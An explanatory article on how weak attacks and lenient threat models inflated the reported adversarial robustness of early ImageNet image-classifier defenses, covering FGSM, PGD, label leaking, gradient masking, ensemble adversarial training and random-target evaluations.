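# How test settings inflated the reported robustness of early ImageNet defenses

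## What an accuracy figure under attack measures

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph by shifting its pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, too little for a person to notice. Researchers have since proposed many defenses, which are changes to a classifier or its training meant to keep its labels correct on altered images. Between 2016 and 2019, several groups reported that their defended classifiers kept much of their accuracy under attack on ImageNet, the standard large test of image classification. Those figures depended heavily on how each group set up its attack.

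In these papers, ImageNet means the classification task of a yearly competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Each photograph has one correct label out of 1,000. The training set has about 1.28 million photographs, and the validation set has another 50,000, 50 per class. Defense papers test on all or some of the validation images. Some classes are much more alike than others. For example, 120 of them are dog breeds, and mistaking one terrier breed for another is a much smaller error than mistaking a terrier for a teapot.

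A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports a clean accuracy of 78.4% for its baseline, an ordinary Inception v3 network. Accuracy under attack is the share of images the classifier still labels correctly after one particular attack has altered them, so it depends on the attack as much as on the classifier.

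### The threat model

An accuracy figure under attack, such as 50%, means little unless the reader knows what the attacker was trying to do and under what limits. Security researchers set this out in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defense, because without one nobody can say which experiment would show that the defense fails.

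The usual limit on what the attacker may change is an L-infinity bound. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one, the attacker must keep

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

where $i$ runs over all the pixel values (three per pixel in a color image). The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A budget of 4/255 lets every value move up or down by as much as 4 units on the 0 to 255 scale, about 1.6% of the range, and a budget of 16/255 allows about 6.3%. There is no limit on how many values move, and normally they all do. Some papers drop the denominator and write $\varepsilon = 16$ for the same thing.

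Accuracy under attack can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses everything about the model, including its weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the attack on a different model and then tries it on the target. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested a defended network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The network's clean accuracy was 87.3%, and a seven-step white-box attack cut that to 50.0%. The same attack left accuracy at 64.2% when computed on a separately trained copy of the network, and at 86.0% when computed on a copy without the defense. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, as is standard in cryptography.

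Accuracy under attack also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns the image to any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier assigns it to one wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. A random-target attack picks that class at random, which on ImageNet means from 999 wrong classes. An attacker who can force a chosen label is more capable than one who can only force a mistake, because every successful targeted attack also causes a mistake. A defense that resists only targeted attacks therefore offers less than one that resists untargeted attacks, as Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) point out in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Attacks with random targets are even easier to resist, because most of the target classes look nothing like the image.

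### FGSM and PGD

Almost all the attacks in this literature follow the gradient of the model's loss. Training reduces the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when a model with weights $\theta$ assigns low probability to the correct label $y$ of image $x$. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one move:

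$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attacker uses the gradient $\nabla_x L$ to find whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. To target a class $t$ instead, the attacker computes the loss for $t$ and moves every value in the direction that lowers it.

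Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a crude step works because neural networks behave fairly linearly. Take a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values with weights of average size $m$. If every value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that hurts the classifier, the sum moves by $\varepsilon m n$. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so even a tiny $\varepsilon$ can change the output a lot.

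FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image for the whole distance. If the loss curves along the way, the step may land somewhere harmless. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection, which for an L-infinity bound clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original.

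PGD leaves the tester with several choices, and a bad choice on any of them makes the attack weaker:

- **Step size and number of steps.** These go together. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by 1 unit per step and took 20 steps at a budget of 16, enough to cross the whole budget. Five such steps would leave most of it unused. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often; if it does, the first number was too small. At a budget of 8/255 and 1 unit per step, they expect white-box attacks on ImageNet to settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite a case that needed a million.
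- **Random start.** The attacker begins from a random point inside the budget, because the gradient at the original image may be uninformative.
- **Restarts.** The attacker repeats the whole run from new random points and keeps the best result.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of why restarts matter. The input is a single number, there are three classes, and the classifier makes a mistake only near the left end of the allowed interval, but the loss rises toward both ends. A run that starts in the right half climbs to the right end, where the label is still correct, and stops there. So although the mistake is always present, one run finds it half the time and two runs find it 75% of the time.

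With real networks the effect looks like this. Mądry and colleagues attacked one defended network for MNIST (handwritten digits) with a budget of 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale, without changing the network between rows:

| White-box attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
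| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Gowal and colleagues later lowered the accuracy of the group's public MNIST model to 88.21% just by tuning ordinary PGD. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy varied more between attacks, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

### Training against an attack

The same attacks also serve as a defense. In adversarial training, the developer runs an attack against the model as it learns and trains on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

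$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most, which is the inner maximum. The developer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over images and labels, which is the outer minimum. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice a few steps of PGD approximate the solution.

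Each of those steps requires another pass through the network for every batch of training images, so developers have a strong reason to use few of them. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks against PGD with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and measured how far the loss around each training image departed from a linear approximation. The loss was close to linear with four or more steps but extremely nonlinear with one or two. When the loss is that nonlinear, the gradient is a poor guide, and an attack that follows it can fail even though adversarial examples exist nearby, a problem called gradient masking. A network trained against a weak attack may therefore do well when tested with a weak attack, for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

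### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

What most readers want to know is the robust accuracy: the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. For a classifier $f$ and $N$ test images,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, so an image counts as 0 if even one $\delta$ makes the label wrong.

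A real attack tries a handful of perturbations per image. If an image is robust, none of them can work, so every robust image survives the attack. The reverse doesn't hold, since an image may survive only because the attack missed the perturbation that would have worked. Hence

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}$$

for any attack that respects the threat model. Checking every perturbation is out of the question. At a budget of 4/255, each of 150,528 pixel values has up to nine whole-number settings, which makes up to $9^{150{,}528}$ images to try for one photograph. There is no general shortcut either: Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Mathematical certificates can bound robust accuracy from below, but those bounds are often far too low, particularly for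 networks whose developers did not train them with certification in mind.

Testing more images reduces the sampling error in clean accuracy, which can be too high or too low, but it doesn't correct the error from a weak attack, which always makes a defense look more robust than it is. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) called the gap between the true risk and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack. This gap can account for all of the measured accuracy. One ImageNet defense they tested, a denoiser that cleans up the image before classification, scored 75% at a budget of 2/255 under the kind of attack its developers had used, but 0% under a better attack.

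Occasionally a reported figure is clearly impossible. An attacker with a budget of half the pixel range can turn every picture into the same uniform gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues found an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 of the range, based on tests with FGSM only.

Testers can tighten the bound by pooling attacks image by image, counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. AutoAttack, the standard test in *RobustBench*, runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the model has classified correctly so far. It also helps to pool untargeted attacks, which try to cause any mistake, with targeted attacks, which try to cause a chosen one. Causing any mistake is easier in theory, but an untargeted attack usually lowers the correct label's score while a targeted attack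 raises another label's, and either search can get stuck where the other doesn't. On the MNIST network above, a 40-step targeted attack left 92.7% accuracy, slightly less than the 93.2% left by the untargeted one. Gowal and colleagues' attack therefore targets each wrong class in turn and counts the image as misclassified if any attempt succeeds.

### Accuracy and success rate do not add up to 100%

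Papers on targeted attacks often report the attack success rate, the share of images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Subtracting this rate from 100% doesn't measure robustness, because the remainder can include images that the classifier assigns to other wrong classes. This follows from the definitions in Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*.

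Suppose a classifier labels 700 of 1,000 test images correctly. A tester runs a random-target attack on all 1,000. The classifier then labels 450 images correctly, all of them from the original 700. It puts 200 in their target classes and 350 in other wrong classes.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 450 correct, of 1,000 | 45% |
| Success rate, scored as targeted | 200 in the target class, of 1,000 | 20% |
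| Success rate, scored as untargeted | 250 newly wrong, of the 700 correct at first | 35.7% |

Accuracy under attack (45%) and targeted success (20%) add up to 65%. The other 35% are images that the classifier assigned to a wrong class other than the target. Someone who saw only the targeted success rate and subtracted it from 100% would overestimate accuracy under attack as 80%, which is higher than the classifier's clean accuracy of 70%.

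The untargeted success rate has a different denominator because Dong and colleagues count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The rate equals 100% minus accuracy under attack only when clean accuracy is 100%, as *RobustBlack* (2024) states. Otherwise, accuracy under attack is clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate, which here is 70% × (1 − 0.357), or 45%.

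Engstrom and colleagues retested networks trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defense that rewards similar outputs on the clean and altered versions of an image. At a perturbation size of 16/255, their random-target attack succeeded on 98.6% of images and left an accuracy of 0.6%. The other 0.8% of images were misclassified, but not as the target class. This gap was small because the attack almost always reached its target. A targeted attack that often misses can leave a much larger gap, and those are the cases where a defense looks good. Qin and colleagues reported success rate for random-target attacks and accuracy for untargeted ones.

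### Weak attacks and easy threat models

One way an accuracy figure can mislead is that the attack is too weak to find perturbations that the threat model allows and that would fool the classifier. Too few steps, a poor step size, no restarts and gradient masking can all make an attack miss them. None of these belongs in a threat model. Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000. They ask for adaptive attacks, designed for the particular defense, because an existing attack's default settings suit earlier defenses.

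An easy threat model can also inflate reported robustness. The attack may be as strong as possible and the figure correct, but the rules may favor the defender more than readers assume, for example by giving the attacker a small budget, hiding the model's weights, or setting a goal that is hard to reach. A better attack under the same rules won't lower such a figure by much.

A retest has to distinguish between improving the attack and changing the rules. If an improved attack drives the accuracy to zero under the original rules, the original claim was false. A result under different rules may be well worth knowing, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break, because the original claim did not cover that attacker.

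Accuracy under a random-target attack may be a sound measure of robustness to an attacker who wants one particular wrong label, but as an estimate of robust accuracy it comes from a weak attack, which tries only one of the 999 wrong classes. Robust accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so a classifier's robust accuracy can never be higher at the larger budget, and readers can learn very little from comparing two defenses at different budgets.

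The ImageNet evaluations of 2016 to 2019 differed in four settings: the attacker's goal, the perturbation budget, the number of attack steps and the number of test images. The goal and budget are part of the threat model, and the number of steps is part of the attack. The number of test images is part of neither, but a small sample adds random error that can raise or lower the measured accuracy.

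## Single-step adversarial training tested with single-step attacks

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues first applied adversarial training to ImageNet, after earlier work had used small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. With perturbations of up to 16/255, their network was 73.9% accurate under the one-step attack used in its training, but only 1.5% accurate under a 20-step version of the same attack.

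### The first adversarial training on ImageNet

The group trained Inception v3 in batches of 32 images. In each batch they attacked 16 of the images, using the network's current weights, and put the altered versions in place of the originals. The loss was a weighted average over the two halves:

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{altered}} L(\theta, x'_i, y_i)\Big)$$

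Here $m = 32$ is the batch size, $k = 16$ is the number of altered images, and $\lambda = 0.3$ is the weight of an altered image relative to a clean one. The altered half of the batch therefore had about 23% of the total weight. Altering all 32 images lowered clean accuracy from 77.6% to 76.3% and barely changed accuracy under attack.

The training procedure drew a new perturbation budget between 0 and 16/255 for each altered image, because a network trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget.

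They compared several one-step attacks and chose a targeted variant of FGSM. It finds the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the image, then takes one step of the maximum allowed size toward that class.

This attack is targeted, but the group scored it by accuracy, so any wrong label counted as an error. They tested on the whole validation set. The iterative attacks in the table below are PGD without the random start, with 5 steps at 4/255, 10 at 8/255 and 20 at 16/255.

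| Attack | Network | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | Undefended | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step, least likely class | Trained | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Undefended | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Trained | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
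| Iterative, untargeted | Undefended | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative, untargeted | Trained | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Even without the iterative rows, the problem shows in the trained network's accuracy under the one-step attack, which rises from 73.5% at 2/255 to 74.5% at 8/255. Robust accuracy can't rise with the perturbation budget, so the one-step attack at 8/255 must be missing perturbations that it finds at 2/255.

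Compared with the iterative rows, the one-step test overstated robust accuracy by at least 72 points at 16/255. The untargeted iterative attack wasn't a good test either, since it left accuracy at 23.2% where the targeted one left 1.5%. Under the untargeted attack, the trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one.

Kurakin and colleagues wrote that one-step training does not make a network robust to iterative attacks, and in their abstract they claimed robustness only to single-step methods. They also tried training on iterative attacks, which took a lot of computation and brought no benefit, and they suspected that much larger networks might be needed.

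They argued that the weakness might matter less in practice because an attacker without the weights must rely on transfer, and iterative attacks transferred badly. They computed attacks on one network at 16/255, kept those that fooled it, and tried them on another. FGSM images fooled the second network 47% to 59% of the time, but iterative least-likely images did so only 9% to 15% of the time. They inferred an "indirect robustness" to attackers without access to the model. But all four networks in that experiment were undefended, so it didn't measure how well attacks transfer to an adversarially trained network.

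### Label leaking

The group had a reason to avoid ordinary FGSM. When they trained and tested a network with it, accuracy rose from 76.6% on clean images to 86.2% under attack at 2/255 and 88.7% at 8/255. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged is one of the allowed perturbations, so the 88.7% must be at least 12 points too high.

Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking and explained it roughly as follows:

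1. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss for the correct label. The pattern of small increases and decreases that it adds to the image therefore depends on that label.
2. A single step produces a simple and predictable pattern. During training the network sees many such patterns, each paired with the correct label, and can learn to recognize which label goes with which pattern.
3. At test time the tester again computes the attack from the correct label, which adds a hint to the image. The network can then get some photographs right that it would have misclassified without the attack.

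The least-likely attack avoids this because it picks its target from the network's output without using the correct label, so its pattern contains no information about the correct label that wasn't already in the clean image. A network trained and tested this way scored 77.3% on clean images and between 72.0% and 73.4% under attack. Random target classes gave similar results. The group recommended that testers who want to keep FGSM replace the correct label with the network's predicted label. If the network misclassifies the clean image, the attack then uses that wrong label and doesn't reveal the correct one. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their patterns are more varied.

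Label leaking can also go unnoticed. The group re-examined an MNIST classifier from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper and found that it leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images. Nobody had spotted this because the attack caused many more errors than the leak corrected.

Avoiding the correct label in training isn't always enough, though. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network on the least-likely attack only. It scored 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% under FGSM at 16/255, although its training included no FGSM examples. Under an iterative attack at only 4/255, its accuracy was 9.2%. The paper suggests a geometric explanation for the high FGSM score. At budgets of about 1 to 3 units, the gradient at the altered image correlated slightly negatively with the gradient at the clean image. Going further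 in the original direction would then lower the loss again, so a large FGSM step overshoots the region of high loss.

Removing label leaking eliminated the ImageNet scores that exceeded clean accuracy, but most of the overestimate remained. The resulting score of 72% looked plausible because it was below clean accuracy, but it was still about 70 points higher than accuracy under the iterative attack.

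### The degenerate minimum

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained the rest of the overestimate. One-step training minimizes the loss on images altered along the network's own gradient. This loss can fall because the network becomes robust, so that no allowed perturbation raises the loss much, or because its gradient comes to point in a harmless direction while the network stays about as vulnerable as an undefended one. The paper calls the second solution a degenerate minimum. Once a network reaches it, the attack used in training produces only easy images, so the loss on them is small and further training does little to move the network out.

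*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) tested the 2016 network for this, along with an Inception ResNet v2 that the group trained in the same way. The first evidence comes from comparing white-box and transfer attacks. The paper's final version gives error rates on 10,000 test images at 16/256, practically the same budget as 16/255. Converted to accuracy, the 2016 network kept 73.4% under the white-box one-step attack but only 63.7% when the group computed the same attack on an undefended Inception v4. An attacker who knows the weights can do anything that an attacker without them can, including a transfer attack, so if accuracy is higher under the white-box attack, that attack must be failing for reasons other than robustness.

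The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a strong iterative attack reached on an undefended Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The ratio was lower for the trained network because its loss curved sharply close to each image, which produced gradient masking. The loss had not become flat around the images, since the trained network's gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10).

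That suggested a simple fix for the attack. Before computing the gradient, the attacker takes a small random step to get away from the curved region:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big), \qquad x'' = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha) \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

The attack's first step has size $\alpha$ and a random direction, and its second uses the rest of the perturbation budget to follow the gradient, so it still needs only one gradient computation. On ImageNet, $\alpha$ was $\varepsilon/2$ and the gradient step again aimed at the least likely class. Adding the random step cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 73.4% to 35.2%, while the undefended network lost only about 10 points. Two ordinary gradient steps reduced the trained network's accuracy only to 41.7%, so a random first step worked better than following this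 network's gradient near the original images.

Tramèr and colleagues showed an extreme case of this on MNIST. They raised the FGSM budget to the whole pixel range, which in effect replaces the digit with the pattern of gradient signs. A network trained on FGSM still labeled 43% of these images correctly, and in many cases the gradient had traced out the digit.

The random step helped much less as a training method. An MNIST network trained on the new attack reached over 90% accuracy under that attack but 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD. Researchers now call this kind of failure catastrophic overfitting, and it can be partly fixed. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to networks learning information embedded in the one-step perturbations themselves, an explanation similar to label leaking. Adding suitable noise to the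 training attack reduces the problem without extra computation, but *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that even a leading method of this kind still fails at larger perturbation budgets. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a modified one-step method reached 49.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, while one of three training runs collapsed when the same recipe used a plain FGSM step. One-step training can therefore produce real robustness, at least on small images.

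### Ensemble training and the claim about transfer attacks

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which computes some of the altered training images on other networks that were trained beforehand and then frozen. The network in training can't weaken those attacks by distorting its own gradient, so it has to learn to classify the images. From batch to batch, the group alternated between computing the attack on the network in training and on one of two or three frozen networks.

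"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" claimed robustness only to transfer attacks. It assumed an attacker who knows the architecture and the training procedure but not the weights, and who can't query the model. The paper agreed that white-box security is the stronger goal, but argued that ordinary security measures can often keep a deployed model's weights secret, which makes the weaker goal reasonable and more achievable. Under this assumption, iterative attacks matter only to the extent that they transfer, and the 2016 results suggested that they transfer poorly. The paper also gave a theoretical bound on the error under future transfer attacks, but the bound holds only if those attacks are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training.

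They ran 20 transfer attacks from three networks not used in training, and from the three combined, and reported the worst result. The table shows accuracy, converted from their error rates.

| Network | Training | Clean | White-box, one step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Undefended | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3 | One-step | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two frozen networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
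| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three frozen networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Undefended | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | One-step | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two frozen networks | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Compared with one-step training, ensemble training improved results against transferred attacks by about 7 points but worsened results against white-box attacks. The white-box drop is largely a loss of false robustness, because ensemble training reduced gradient masking. The ratio of one-step to iterative loss rose from 7% to 13% with two frozen networks and to 18% with three, close to the 19% of an undefended network.

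The white-box column covers only the one-step attack. Tramèr and colleagues stated that their networks were not robust to white-box iterative attacks or to the attack with the random step. They said the error rates were similar to those of the 2016 network but left out the figures "for brevity". A reader who looked only at the table would therefore see white-box accuracies of up to 74% and miss this weakness.

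A public competition at the NIPS conference in 2017 seemed to support the transfer claim. The organizers, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*), ran every submitted attack against every defense and scored each defense by how many altered images it classified correctly. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the first development round, with 95.3%. Its accuracy on the unaltered images was 97.9%, because the organizers had picked easy ones. The score was also an average over all attacks, so good results against weak attacks could offset poor results against strong ones. The winner of the final round also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy was as low as 11.8% under some attacks. The defense with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly altered each image before passing it to the released ensemble-trained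 network.

### The retests

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) compared both earlier defenses with its own. It reported each network's worst accuracy over a set of targeted white-box attacks with budgets of up to 16/255 and up to 10 steps. The 2016 network scored 1.5%, ensemble adversarial training 1.3%, and an undefended network 0.7%.

The 1.5% probably repeats Kurakin and colleagues' own 2016 figure for the 20-step attack, which it matches to the decimal. The 0.7% for the undefended network also matches their results, as do both top-5 accuracies, which count an image as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The 1.3% adds a measurement of the weakness that Tramèr and colleagues had described only in words. It doesn't refute them, since they had never claimed robustness to an attacker who knows the weights.

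The transfer retest is more damaging because it stays within their threat model. Kannan and colleagues computed an iterative random-target attack on a network trained with adversarial logit pairing and ran it on the ensemble-trained Inception v3. Accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.1%, slightly below the 48.8% that an undefended Inception v3 had kept under the worst of the original 20 attacks. They suspected that the attack was more effective because its source network had been trained on multi-step attacks. The original 20 attacks varied in method, but all came from undefended networks.

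Na and colleagues had found earlier evidence, in 2017, that the source network matters. They computed iterative attacks on CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on other networks with different starting weights. A network with one-step adversarial training kept 55.8% accuracy when the attack came from an undefended network, but 28.5% when it came from another network trained in the same way. An undefended network kept 2.7% accuracy against attacks from another undefended network and 60.1% against attacks from an adversarially trained one. Iterative attacks thus transferred well when the source and target had the same kind of training. A low transfer rate between two undefended networks is therefore weak evidence about a defended target, which was the gap in the 2016 argument for indirect robustness.

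Better attack methods further lowered accuracy under transfer attacks, even when the source model was undefended. *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) describes an attack that gives more weight to the part of the gradient that flows through skip connections, which are shortcuts that carry a signal past a group of layers in networks such as ResNet. Ordinary PGD examples computed on a ResNet-152 at 16/255 fooled the Inception v3 ensemble-trained with two frozen networks on 12.5% of images. The new method raised this to 31.6%, and to 52.6% when combined with an earlier technique designed for adversarially trained targets. All three attacks were untargeted and used the same source, target and budget.

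Tramèr and colleagues have since added notes on such results to their paper. The current version of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that a transfer attack Wu and colleagues published in 2020 causes an error rate of at least 78% on every network in the table above. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 has 22% accuracy under this attack, compared with 73.0% under the worst of the original attacks.

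## The advice to aim ImageNet attacks at random classes

Kannan and colleagues tested their ImageNet defense only with targeted attacks, following a recommendation in another paper. That recommendation was about how to show that an attack is strong, and using it to evaluate a defense makes the test easier to pass.

### Where the advice came from

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio made an early version of the argument in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016). The simplest attacks raised the loss for the correct label without targeting a particular wrong one. The researchers considered this good enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have few classes, all very distinct. On ImageNet, it could produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. They therefore introduced the iterative least-likely-class attack, which targets a class that usually looks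 nothing like the photograph. A successful attack might make the classifier label a dog as an airplane. They wanted to show that altered images still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them, and such a large error is more convincing evidence than a confusion between similar breeds.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured how much an attacker must change an image to get a chosen label. They chose the target label in three ways. For the average case, they picked a wrong class at random. For the best and worst cases, they attacked every wrong class and reported the easiest and hardest, respectively. On ImageNet, they approximated the best and worst cases with 100 sampled targets to save computation.

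Carlini and Wagner left out untargeted attacks as less powerful. However, a footnote in their paper describes an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way to attack every target and keep the closest result, which is their best case. The best case determines robust accuracy, since an image is robust only if the attack can't reach even its easiest wrong class. Carlini and Wagner ran the best, average and worst cases, but the later ImageNet evaluations that used random targets included only the average case.

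### From attacks to defenses

The recommendation that Kannan and colleagues followed comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018). They examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Two of the nine claimed robustness on ImageNet, and the new attacks reduced the accuracy of both to 0%. The attacks were untargeted on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but had random targets on ImageNet. They explained that targeted examples are strictly harder to generate and, in their view, "a more meaningful metric, especially for this dataset".

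Succeeding at the harder task strengthened their case as attackers. A defender has the opposite burden because, as the same paper points out, a defender must show that no attack can succeed, while one working attack is enough to break a defense.

The version of 31 July 2018 applies this to the choice of target. It calls targeted success more meaningful "for evaluating attacks" and adds that the harder task for a defender is showing robustness to untargeted attacks. A footnote gives the example of a German shepherd classified as a Doberman, an error that may not mean much. Earlier text of the passage contains neither the quoted phrase nor the sentence about defenders.

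Kannan and colleagues published in March 2018, four months before that version. They paraphrased the advice by calling accuracy under targeted attacks "a much more meaningful metric" than accuracy under untargeted ones, because an untargeted attack may only swap two similar dog breeds. They therefore reported only targeted attacks on ImageNet, and also trained only on them. They disclosed both choices and gave their reason under its own heading. The text available to them didn't restrict the advice to attacks, although it came from a paper about breaking defenses.

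Engstrom and colleagues, who include Athalye, objected that the recommendation does not extend to showing that a defense is secure or to adversarial training. The min-max formulation of adversarial training calls for the perturbation that most raises the loss for the correct label, whereas a targeted attack lowers the loss for some other label. These goals overlap, but the perturbation that most lowers the loss for "teapot" usually isn't the one that most raises the loss for "husky", so a developer who uses targeted attacks trains on perturbations milder than the worst case.

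### How much one random target can miss

The size of the effect depends on how many wrong classes an attacker can reach. For image $i$, let $r_i$ be the number of wrong classes that at least one allowed perturbation produces. A perfect untargeted attack causes an error whenever $r_i$ is at least 1, so accuracy under it is the share of images with $r_i = 0$, which is the robust accuracy. (An image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack has $r_i \ge 1$, because leaving it unchanged is allowed.)

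A perfect targeted attack reaches a randomly drawn target with probability $r_i/999$. If the target is out of reach, the attack may still push the image into some other wrong class. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the image keeps its correct label in that situation. Averaged over the random draws, accuracy is then

$$A_{\text{random}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1-\frac{r_i}{999}\Big)\,q_i$$

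When $r_i = 0$, no perturbation can change the label, so $q_i = 1$ and the image adds a full 1 to the sum. Separating out those images gives

$$A_{\text{random}} = A_{\text{untargeted}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,r_i \ge 1}\Big(1-\frac{r_i}{999}\Big)\,q_i \;\ge\; A_{\text{untargeted}}$$

The last sum can't be negative, and it is exactly the amount by which a random-target test overstates robust accuracy.

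The inequality holds if the untargeted attack is perfect, even if the targeted attack is not, because any image that survives a perfect untargeted attack is robust and will survive every other attack too. Real untargeted attacks can be far from perfect, and then the order can reverse, as it did when Kurakin and colleagues ran iterative attacks on their adversarially trained network.

As an example, take 1,000 images that a classifier labels correctly, and suppose that an attacker can push each of them into exactly 5 of the 999 wrong classes. A perfect untargeted attack succeeds on every image, so robust accuracy is 0%. A random target is reachable with probability 5/999, or about 0.5%. Accuracy under the random-target attack then depends almost entirely on what happens to the other 99.5%:

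| Share of missed attacks that still cause an error | Targeted success rate | Accuracy under the random-target attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Half | 0.5% | 49.7% | 0% |
| Nine in ten | 0.5% | 9.9% | 0% |

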